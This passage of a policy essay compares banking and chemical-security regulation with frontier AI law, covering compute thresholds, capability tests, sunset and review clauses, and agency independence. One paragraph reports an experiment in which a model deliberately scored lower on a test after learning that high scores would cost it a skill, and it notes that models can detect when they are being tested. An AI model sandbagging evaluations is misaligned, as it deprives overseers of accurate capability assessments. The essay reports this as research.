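Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In 2022 they spent more than seven months preparing a broader agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

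### Would the old line have saved SVB?

Critics of the Fed's review put less weight on the 2018 law. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports an argument that ordinary supervision, which covers every bank, was more likely than the special standards to catch SVB's problems. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* points to inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions.

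Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on supervision and the bank's management, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). She ordered a new review from an outside firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as internal, with a short timetable and limited scope. When Bowman announced initial findings in September 2026, she said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026).

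A February letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) replies that several government reviews had already found deregulation to be a key contributor. A second Senate Banking Committee letter, from June, points out that Bowman herself voted for the 2019 changes. It also alleges a conflict of interest because of Starling's connection with Randal Quarles, who was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when the changes were made. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the initial findings mostly assess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence so far.

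The 2023 review has a similar weakness, since Michael Barr, a Biden appointee, led it. The Fed's official account of why its safeguards failed has therefore changed with the government. Bowman is now citing the new review as she restructures bank supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*.

The bank's figures suggest that the $50 billion line would not have been enough by itself. A separate part of the Federal Reserve review calculates that SVB would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough liquid assets to meet 30 days of withdrawals under stress. In February 2023 it would have had only 83 per cent of the required amount, a shortfall of about $14 billion.

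But the $50 billion threshold did not trigger the full ratio. Before 2019, the full ratio applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and SVB met only the second condition. Other banks above $50 billion faced a reduced ratio, about 70 per cent of the full one, according to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*. SVB would have passed a similar reduced ratio in every month of its last year. So the rules would have caught SVB only because of its foreign business, which had little to do with its collapse. Even then, another $14 billion would have covered only a tenth of the $140 billion that customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw.

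SVB would also have looked safe under the old capital rules. They would have counted some of its losses on securities, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still far above the minimum. They would not have counted losses on securities that SVB planned to hold until they matured. Those losses were about $15 billion according to the bank's accounts, more than the $13.7 billion of capital in that ratio. A stress test in 2022 might also have missed the danger, because the Fed's main scenario that year assumed a recession with short-term interest rates near zero.

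Moving the threshold probably did the most harm by delaying the arrival of a larger and more demanding team of supervisors. This is uncertain, and the Fed's reviewers admit that it is hard to divide the blame from a single failure. Their account also conflicts less with Bowman's than the dispute suggests. Supervisors may have known about the risks and still held back because their superiors had told them, in effect, to go easier on banks.

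### How thresholds go wrong

The banking cases contain five distinct failures, each with a likely counterpart in AI.

| Failure | In banking | In a frontier AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the line | Congress raised $50 billion to $250 billion | An agency raises 10^26 operations to 10^27 |
| The company games the measure | SVB breached its own limit on interest-rate risk, then changed the assumptions in its model | A developer leaves part of its training out of the count |
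| The measure lags | Capital fell after loans had gone bad | Testers discover an ability months after release |
| The regulator hesitates | Supervisors kept gathering evidence on SVB | A safety office keeps asking for one more test |
| The line loses its meaning | A standard ratio made SVB's deposits look stable, though most were uninsured and could leave in a day | Developers reach the same ability with much less computation |

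The remedies conflict, since a threshold that a hostile government can't easily change is also hard to update. A fixed threshold can become too strict, as many people thought the $50 billion threshold had by 2018, which gives even moderate legislators a reason to reopen the law.

### AI thresholds and who may change them

For an ordinary language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of word fragments in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold and below the American ones.

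| Rule | Trigger | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Secretary |
| California's 2025 frontier law | 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The state legislature |
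| Trump's June 2026 order | A classified test of hacking ability | Federal officials, led by the NSA |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses what the AI Act calls "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users, which makes the rule harder to evade. Together, these provisions give the Commission plenty of room to be lenient or severe as opinion changes.

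California's governor asked a group of experts for advice in September 2024. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises governments to decide first what they want a threshold to achieve, and then to keep a way of updating the number or replacing the measure. The law that California passed three months after the report follows this advice only in part. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them, which prevents officials from raising the threshold quietly but also from correcting it quickly.

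Revenue is easier to measure than computation because companies already keep audited accounts. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't escape the rule by splitting itself up. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell yet could train a very capable model and still fall below the threshold. Like Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold, California's $500 million threshold isn't indexed, so it will cover more companies as the industry grows.

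### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10^25. That developer would owe no duty under a 10^26 threshold.

The real rate is uncertain. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was about five to 14 months.

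| Rate of improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, a model trained with 10^26 operations can be matched with 10^25 operations about 27 months later. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, dangerous abilities may spread to small developers more slowly than the table suggests. Both studies cover models only up to 2023. Epoch also measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone make a weapon.

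Drift also happens in the other direction. A fixed threshold covers more models over time because leading developers have used several times more computation each year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

A legislature could make the threshold change automatically, but it would first have to choose a direction. If the law is about one known danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If it fell threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would reach 1.2 × 10^24 after four years and cover many developers. If the law is about unknown dangers in the newest models, the threshold should rise with the frontier, or the law could cover the ten largest training runs each year. A rising threshold would exempt older models even if people could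 still misuse them. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to make this choice before they pick a number, and a single figure such as 10^26 leaves it unclear which choice the legislature made.

### Testing for the ability itself

A capability trigger avoids most of this drift because it applies no matter how little computation the developer used, but it is hard to find out what a model can do.

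Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. Better instructions, more software tools or more time to work on a problem can raise a model's score after release. A developer that would rather not find a dangerous ability also has a reason to test half-heartedly.

The model may also behave differently under test. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic exam and access to a document saying that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from almost perfect to about a third. The researchers had planted the document, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary testing. But the setup closely resembles a capability trigger, in which a high score has consequences. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues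 found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though not as well as people could.

Secrecy makes the June 2026 order's test harder to cheat, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. It also reduces legal certainty, because a developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will reach the pass mark. Nobody outside government can tell whether officials have changed the pass mark or whether they apply it equally to companies they like and dislike. Officials could remove much of this problem by publishing the pass mark and a description of the method while keeping the questions secret.

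| | Compute threshold | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal certainty** | High, because a developer can estimate the total before training | Low, because the result comes after training and may be open to dispute |
| **Ease of measurement** | Fairly easy, though rules must say which stages of training count | Hard, and dependent on skilled testers |
| **Main way to game it** | Use less training and more computation when the model runs, or copy abilities from a larger model | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on the test |
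| **Drift** | Fast | Slow, though testers must keep updating the tests |
| **Exposure to political pressure** | A change is simple to make but easy for outsiders to notice | Officials can change the result through many small judgements that outsiders may never see |

The two triggers work better together. Computation is a simple way to determine who must run tests, and the test results can determine who owes the heavier duties. A poor score is weak evidence of safety, so it shouldn't release a developer from testing later versions. The safety office would also need the power to order tests on a model below the compute threshold if it had good reason to suspect a problem. Otherwise, dangerous models that are cheap to train would escape the rules entirely.

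A statute can limit how far regulators may move a threshold. For prompt corrective action, Congress let regulators set most of the ratios but wrote into the statute that the last tier could never start below 2 per cent. An AI law could likewise let the office choose any compute threshold between, say, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and require a new statute to go outside that range. This would prevent a deregulating administration from exempting every existing developer by raising the threshold to 10^30, or a frightened one from extending the duty to university laboratories by lowering it to 10^22. Congress itself could still move the line, as it did in 2018. On the central estimate of drift, the range would also be out of date within about three years, so the legislature would have to revisit it on a schedule.

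## Do sunset and review clauses protect a rule or help to end it?

A legislature that expects a rule to go out of date can set a deadline for reconsidering it. It can do this in at least five ways, which differ most in what happens if nobody acts by the deadline.

| Form | Example | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard sunset | US chemical-plant security programme | The law ends |
| Sunset with a guaranteed renewal vote | Romano's proposal for financial crisis laws | The law ends, but opponents cannot keep the renewal from reaching a vote |
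| Expiring budget authority | EPA's power to charge fees for chemical reviews | The duties remain, but the agency has less money to carry them out |
| Review with the rule left in force | Yearly review of definitions in California's frontier AI law | The rule continues unchanged |
| Review that must end in a new decision | Air quality standards under the Clean Air Act | The old standard continues, and citizens can sue to force a decision |

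Whether a rule continues or expires by default matters because a bill can stop at many points in American lawmaking. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President each independently have a 70 per cent chance of supporting a safety rule five years after it passed. All three will support it 34 per cent of the time and all three will oppose it 3 per cent of the time. In the other 63 per cent of cases they disagree, so they can neither repeal a permanent rule nor renew a temporary one. The permanent rule therefore has a 97 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 34 per cent for the temporary one.

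By the same arithmetic, a sunset is better if the rule has turned out badly. Even if each of the three has only a 30 per cent chance of supporting the rule, a permanent rule survives 66 per cent of the time, because repeal needs all three to agree. In practice parties vote together, so the three disagree less often than this calculation assumes, but Senate procedure adds further ways to block a bill.

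### The case for laws that expire

Romano wants financial laws that Congress passes in a crisis to expire after five or six years unless a better-informed Congress votes for them again. She doubts that an expiry date alone would produce a serious reassessment, so the statute would also specify what the review should measure. For Dodd-Frank, that might include whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts would recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the congressional committees ignored the recommendation, it would go to a vote automatically, and a limit on debate could rule out a filibuster.

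*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano 2014) adds that companies might also lobby less fiercely over the detailed rules if they knew they would get a second chance. If an agency still hadn't written the rules when the review was due, Congress could postpone the review or take the delay as a sign that the original instruction was a mistake. The second option would reward companies for stalling. Romano thinks regulators have a strong incentive to carry out instructions promptly, because Congress can call them to account, but that incentive did not get Dodd-Frank's rule on bankers' pay written.

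Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary laws are much more common than people assume, and notes that the first Congress put an expiry date on its law taxing imports. He thinks they suit newly recognised risks especially well, because legislators' first judgement is likely to be wrong and both experts and the public tend to overestimate such risks at first. Telling a frightened legislature to wait is unrealistic, and sometimes it is right to act, so Gersen would let it act for a limited time. He compares this to venture capitalists, who fund projects in stages so that they can abandon those that disappoint. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they will need the same legislators' votes again in a few years.

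Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws are clearly easier to maintain. Congress has to pass a temporary law twice to keep it in force, but he points out that permanent laws need defending every year, while opponents seldom attack a law that is about to expire.

He also sees two problems with using a temporary law as an experiment. Legislators may ignore the results, as Congress did when it kept extending a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. And companies may behave differently if they expect the law to end. An AI developer facing a three-year testing duty might hire contractors instead of training its own staff. The tests would then be worse than under a permanent duty, and Congress might drop the duty because of the poor results.

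### The objection that expiry gives opponents a veto

Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, rejected sunsets for regulatory programmes. According to Romano, he feared that a minority in Congress could destroy a programme most members supported by keeping its renewal in committee or filibustering it. He preferred a scheduled review after which the programme would continue unless Congress voted to change it. Romano's automatic vote and limit on debate would prevent both tactics, but a President could still veto the renewal, or one hostile chamber could vote it down.

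McDonnell objects mainly to the timing of sunset clauses, because the industry has often regained its influence after five or six years. He writes that expecting Congress to renew tough but good rules at that point "seems foolhardy". He would rather have independent experts study the law after about five years and propose amendments, or even full repeal, while the law stays in force. He accepts that a public review has some value.

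Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find this argument persuasive for tax law but think she applies it too widely.

In the late 1970s, 35 American state legislatures passed sunset laws requiring periodic reviews of their agencies. Romano considers these laws a success on balance, because they closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. Several states gave up the reviews because legislators didn't have the time. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study he co-wrote, which found that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. Otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines". Romano's case depends on that threat, because it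 makes legislators take a review seriously, but it also means that a good rule can lapse by accident.

### The chemical-plant programme that lapsed

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to protect chemical plants from terrorists. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran the programme. By 2023 CISA had identified about 3,200 high-risk sites among some 45,000 that held hazardous chemicals. The high-risk sites had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit each one every two years. CISA also checked workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't access.

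Congress had to renew the CFATS programme every few years. One three-year renewal became law only a day before the deadline, according to HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*. The next deadline was 27 July 2023, and two days before it the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for another two years, according to the trade publisher 3E.

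One senator, Rand Paul, then refused to let the bill pass by the Senate's fast-track procedure. The Senate could have overridden him, but that would have taken floor time just before its August recess, and the authority expired. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the main chemical industry associations had wanted the renewal, and that the House committee's senior Democrat blamed its Republican leaders for starting too late. Paul predicted that "nobody will notice". He said companies had had nearly 20 years to secure their plants and were unlikely to tear down their fences.

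He was probably right about the fences. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that an expired law can still affect behaviour, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. But the inspections and watchlist checks stopped when the law lapsed. According to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), CISA had been making about 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. Murray, who ran the programme, also wrote that the agency would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist in the four months since the lapse if the checks had continued.

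That seems too strong. The checks had found just over ten people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years, or roughly one every nine months, so in any four months they were more likely than not to find no one. At the same rate, though, the agency would have missed about four such people by September 2026, when the programme was still closed.

GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit from that month, found that companies and officials considered the loss of the watchlist checks the most serious consequence of the lapse. The checks had covered about 500,000 people and cost CISA around $500,000 a year. GAO recommended finding a way to offer them voluntarily, but CISA disagreed. CISA had never formally assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer had the authority to collect the information needed to do so.

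Restoring the programme would now take more than a vote. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. The 2025 staff cuts caused this drop, rather than the lapse itself, but a programme with legal duties might have been harder to cut. CISA also no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review.

### A fee power that Congress extended in time

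When Congress strengthened the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, it let EPA charge chemical companies for part of the cost of its reviews. That power was due to end on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. The fees paid for about a quarter of the new-chemicals review programme, as Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026) notes. Without the fees, EPA would still have had to carry out the reviews, paying for them entirely from the annual budget.

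Companies waiting for those reviews had their own reason to want the fees renewed, but they also saw a chance to change the Act. In September 2025, more than 100 industry groups asked Congress for faster reviews and new scientific standards (Chemical Processing, *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration*, 2025). Early in 2026, committees in both chambers published drafts that would renew the fees and revise the Act (compared in *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, 2026). The Act's main duties had no expiry date, but the fee deadline helped open them to revision too.

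On 2 September 2026 President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended the fee power (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Congress has to pass such a law to keep the government open when the annual budget is late, so supporters of the fees did not need separate floor time. The chemical-plant programme had no such law to extend it in July 2023. But extending a rule through a funding law also lets Congress renew it without reconsidering it, which defeats the purpose of a sunset.

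### Terrorism insurance, renewed four times

After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and lenders became reluctant to finance large buildings without that cover. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer the cover and committed the government to pay most of the losses above a certain level after a major attack. Legislators expected the insurance market to recover, so they set the programme to expire at the end of 2005.

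Congress renewed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, the last time until the end of 2027, and used the renewals to shift more of the cost to insurers. An attack originally had to cause $5 million of insured losses before the government would pay anything, and by 2020 it had to cause $200 million. The government's share of the losses above each insurer's deductible fell from 90 to 80 per cent. This is roughly how Romano and Gersen hope a sunset will work, although a measure meant to last three years has now lasted more than twenty.

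The programme also lapsed, much as the chemical-security programme did. In December 2014 Senator Tom Coburn blocked the renewal just before Congress went home, and the programme expired on New Year's Eve. The new Congress restored it within two weeks. Property developers, banks and insurers all stood to lose money if it wasn't renewed, and they could show legislators which projects were at risk. When the chemical-security programme lapsed, companies lost a useful service but also escaped inspections and paperwork. The people in most danger lived near the plants, and few of them would have known that the programme existed.

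A safety duty on AI developers would be more like chemical security than terrorism insurance. Developers would save money if the duty lapsed, and the harm to everyone else would be uncertain and hard to see.

### Air standards that stay in force during a review

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of independent scientists. Each limit stays in force until EPA replaces it. EPA must base the limits on health alone, without considering cost, so an administration that wants a weaker limit has to find scientific grounds for it.

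In 1997 the EPA set a yearly limit for fine particles of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, the agency completed another review and kept the limit at 12. In 2024, under Biden, it lowered the limit to 9. If the limit had had a hard sunset in 2020, opponents could have ended it by delaying the decision. Instead, they could only keep it from getting stricter.

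EPA often misses the five-year review deadline, and an old limit can then stay in force long after the evidence has changed. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and kept it for 30 years, while researchers found that much lower exposures damage children's brains. Campaigners from Missouri sued, a judge set a deadline, and in 2008 EPA cut the limit by 90 per cent. So a review clause can protect a rule from repeal but still let it become outdated, unless somebody is able and willing to sue.

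Opponents can also use the review requirement to attack a rule. In November 2025 the second Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit on fine-particle pollution, arguing in part that Biden's EPA had tightened it without the thorough review the Clean Air Act requires.

### Does review protect rules better than expiry?

These cases suggest that a rule is safer with a review clause than with an expiry date, but several others complicate this.

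Some reviews are designed to remove rules. Since 1998 the Federal Communications Commission has had to consider every two years whether competition has made its telecommunications rules unnecessary, and to repeal or change any that no longer serve the public interest. Congress required similar reviews of the limits on owning broadcasters. In 2002 a federal appeals court read that requirement as a presumption in favour of repealing or changing the limits, and it struck down a ban on owning a cable system and a television station in the same area. The wording of a review clause therefore matters as much as the default. A rule is harder to defend when reviewers must decide whether it is still necessary than when they must decide what would best protect health.

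Expiry dates don't always end laws, either. Romano points to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress created in 1974 as an agency that needed periodic renewal and which was still operating decades later. When its authorisation ran out in 2013, Congress kept funding it and it carried on working. Congress has also kept funding work under the Endangered Species Act since that law's authorisation ran out in 1992. These were mild sunsets, because the legal duties stayed in force and only the permission to spend money expired, a lapse Congress can ignore when it writes the budget.

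Hard sunsets have a mixed record with laws that Congress passed in alarm. About half of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a fierce debate and a short extension, Congress renewed most of them, as Gersen recounts. A better example of a sunset working is the independent counsel law, which Congress passed in 1978 in response to Watergate to create prosecutors whom the President could not control. By 1999 both parties had endured long investigations of their own presidents, and they let the law expire without having to agree on a repeal.

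It therefore helps to ask who would lose if nobody renewed the rule. A sunset is fairly safe for a programme whose end would quickly cost organised groups money. It is dangerous for a duty that protects scattered people from a rare accident, where a review that leaves the duty in force works better. For an emergency power that could do serious harm if it outlasted the emergency, a sunset may be worth the risk of losing the power by accident.

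### Review clauses in AI laws

The EU AI Act requires reviews but has no general expiry date, so it stays in force if the European Commission proposes no changes. The version adopted in 2024 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments if needed.

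The Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the member states object. Legislators can therefore take the power back if the Commission abuses it, but merely delaying a vote does not end it.

A scheduled review gives critics an occasion to attack a law, but it doesn't prevent a determined government from reopening the law earlier. The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, long before the first full evaluation was due.

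In California, the law's present definitions stay in force if the legislature ignores the state technology department's yearly recommendations. This protects the law well against accidental repeal but does little to prevent drift, because no one can sue the legislature for failing to act. A stronger version would put the department's recommended definition into effect after, say, six months unless the legislature voted against it. That would speed up corrections but also let a hostile governor's appointees narrow the law unless the legislature objected in time.

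In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It would face the same danger as the chemical-plant security programme, because developers would have little reason to want it back if it lapsed, and a single senator could hold up its renewal.

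A time limit on preemption has the opposite effect, because the states regain their powers if Congress does nothing. Just before the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support. Even five years is long in this field. GPT-4 was less than three and a half years old when the government began asking to see new models before release.

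Congress could combine the two kinds of limit. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report dangerous test results, preempts state laws on the same subject, and gives both provisions the same expiry date. Developers who prefer one national rule to fifty state rules would then have a reason to lobby for renewal, as property developers did for terrorism insurance. They might still try to renew the preemption alone. The law could make that harder by blocking state laws only while the federal duty is in force and the safety office is publishing its tests, although a later Congress could remove those conditions too.

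### How often should anyone review an AI rule?

Reviewing air pollution limits every five years is reasonable because human lungs don't change. In AI, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall about 180-fold in that time, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. A compute threshold meant to track one dangerous ability would be useless for most of that period if officials reviewed it only every five years.

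Legislatures can't review every rule twice a year, and shouldn't try. A full review takes months of gathering evidence, consulting and drafting, and the EPA struggles to finish one in five years. A small safety office on a twice-yearly schedule would do little else. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby, and they can afford to attend all of them.

The parts of a rule go out of date at different speeds, so they need different review intervals. For the invented reporting duty, the office could update its list of tests every six months and reconsider the compute threshold every year, within limits set by the statute. The old tests and threshold would apply until it had finished. An unexpected event could also start a review early, for example if an ordinary model got top marks on a test meant to identify dangerous ones. The basic duty to report changes much less, so independent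 experts could examine it every four or five years and send their recommendations to the legislature for a guaranteed vote. The duty would continue if the vote failed. This would be close to what Breyer and McDonnell wanted.

Emergency powers need a much shorter limit and, unlike other rules, they should lapse by default. If a frightened legislature lets officials block the release of a model, each order could end after 60 or 90 days unless the officials published reasons for extending it, and the power itself could end after two years. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 lasted about three weeks, but only because the Commerce Department chose to lift them.

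The expiry date also matters. In the United States, a four-year sunset puts every renewal at the same point in the presidential term. If a president signs the law in the spring after taking office, each renewal will fall due a few months after an inauguration, when a new administration is most eager to undo its predecessor's work. A three- or five-year interval would at least vary the timing. A deadline shortly before a long recess is a bad choice in any year.

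## Can an independent agency shield a rule from politics?

A statute can set a safety duty, but someone still has to decide which tests count, how to interpret the results and whether to fine a company that hides them. Legislators who distrust their successors have often given these decisions to an independent agency. That became much harder in the United States on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the protection most of these agencies relied on.

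### The parts of independence

An agency can have some of the usual protections without the others. A fixed term lets an official stay on after the President who appointed her has left. If board members' terms end in different years, a new President also has to wait for vacancies. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a seat normally opens every two years, or twice in a presidential term. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices monopolies and unfair business practices, has five members with seven-year terms. That gives a President about three vacancies in four years, though early resignations often open seats sooner.

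Fixed terms do little unless the law also limits the President's power to remove commissioners early. Congress allowed the President to dismiss FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." It also barred either party from holding more than three of the five seats. Members from the minority party rarely win votes, but they see the agency's papers and can warn Congress and the press when the majority drops a case.

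An agency with its own income, such as fees from the companies it supervises, doesn't depend on the annual budget. If it can also bring its own lawsuits, it doesn't need the Justice Department to agree that a case is worth pursuing. It also needs technical staff whom politicians can't easily replace. This may matter most for AI, because a commissioner with a 14-year term can do little if nobody at the agency can judge a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

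### Why lawmakers tie their own hands

The political scientist Terry Moe gave the standard explanation for why governments create independent agencies in 1989. A group that wins control of the government can set up an agency to carry out its policy, but its opponents may be running that agency after the next election. The winners therefore give up some of their own control to deny it to their opponents, by writing detailed instructions, lengthening terms of office and moving the agency outside the President's control.

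Opponents of a new agency are usually strong enough to demand concessions, and Moe pointed out that they use those concessions to make the agency work badly. In 1972 consumer groups won an independent Consumer Product Safety Commission, but Congress made it invite outsiders, including manufacturers, to draft safety standards before it wrote its own, and the procedure was slow. An AI regulator created through compromise could likewise end up well protected from politics but barely able to act.

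David Lewis, another political scientist, found in 2004 that agencies insulated from the President lasted longer than others. In 2002 he had reported that 62 per cent of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had already ended, with changes in political control a main cause. An older study by Herbert Kaufman had made agencies look almost permanent, because 148 of the 175 federal organisations in its 1923 sample still existed in 1973, but its method missed any agency that began and ended between those years.

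This fits Moe's theory, but insulation may not explain the whole difference. Congress probably insulates the agencies it cares about most, and those might have lasted longer anyway. An agency can also survive without doing its job, just as a statute can.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Removal protection owed its legal standing to *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 over policy differences. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid such firings because the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress went on to create many more agencies on the same model.

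In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statute's causes for removal and told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts began with the text of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. The President can't do all the work alone, so other officials act on his behalf. Roberts argued that the President must be able to dismiss officials he no longer trusts, or voters could not hold him responsible for what they do. He cited the first Congress's 1789 decision that a President could dismiss the heads of departments, and a 1926 case about a postmaster. The FTC makes binding rules, judges companies in its own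 proceedings and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts considered all of this executive work, so Congress could not put it beyond the President's control.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution's text and history "make clear that Congress may limit the causes" for which a President removes commissioners (quoted by Ballotpedia). She also relied on 140 years of practice, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Congress had given these agencies wide powers believing that no President would control them. Roberts replied that Congress cannot gain a power the Constitution gives to someone else just by using it for a long time.

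The two sides also differ over what happens to those powers now. In earlier cases the Court struck out only the removal clause of the statute, and Roberts suggested that it would normally do so again. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that the agencies' powers "have just been reassigned to the President". He added that Congress will find it hard to take them back, because a President who wants to keep them can veto the repeal.

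After the ruling, nothing stops a President from firing the other party's members of a mixed-party board and leaving their seats empty, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The FTC already has only Republican members. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more from one administration to the next.

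### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. He had tried to fire her in August 2025, alleging that she had made false statements on mortgage agreements, which she denied. No President had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) held that a Federal Reserve governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding before the President decides whether to remove her. The Court also rejected the government's view that almost any reason would count as "cause". The alleged misconduct must suggest that the governor is unfit for the post, and the President cannot use it as an excuse to choose somebody more agreeable. Otherwise a President could search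 any governor's past for a mistake, and governors would vote on interest rates knowing this.

Roberts reconciled the two decisions by appealing to history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely free of presidential control because it feared political manipulation of money. The Federal Reserve follows that tradition. "Any change in that scheme must come from Congress, not the courts," he wrote, according to the ABA Journal.

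The distinction is open to challenge. The Federal Reserve also writes and enforces binding rules for banks, much like the FTC does for the businesses it regulates, and Justice Thomas would have applied the *Slaughter* rule to the Fed too. The decision was also only interim, and DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that Trump may try again to remove Cook if he follows the proper procedure. But even a generous reading of the exception does little to protect an AI regulator, since no early Congress chartered anything like one.

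### How the consumer bureau lost its shields

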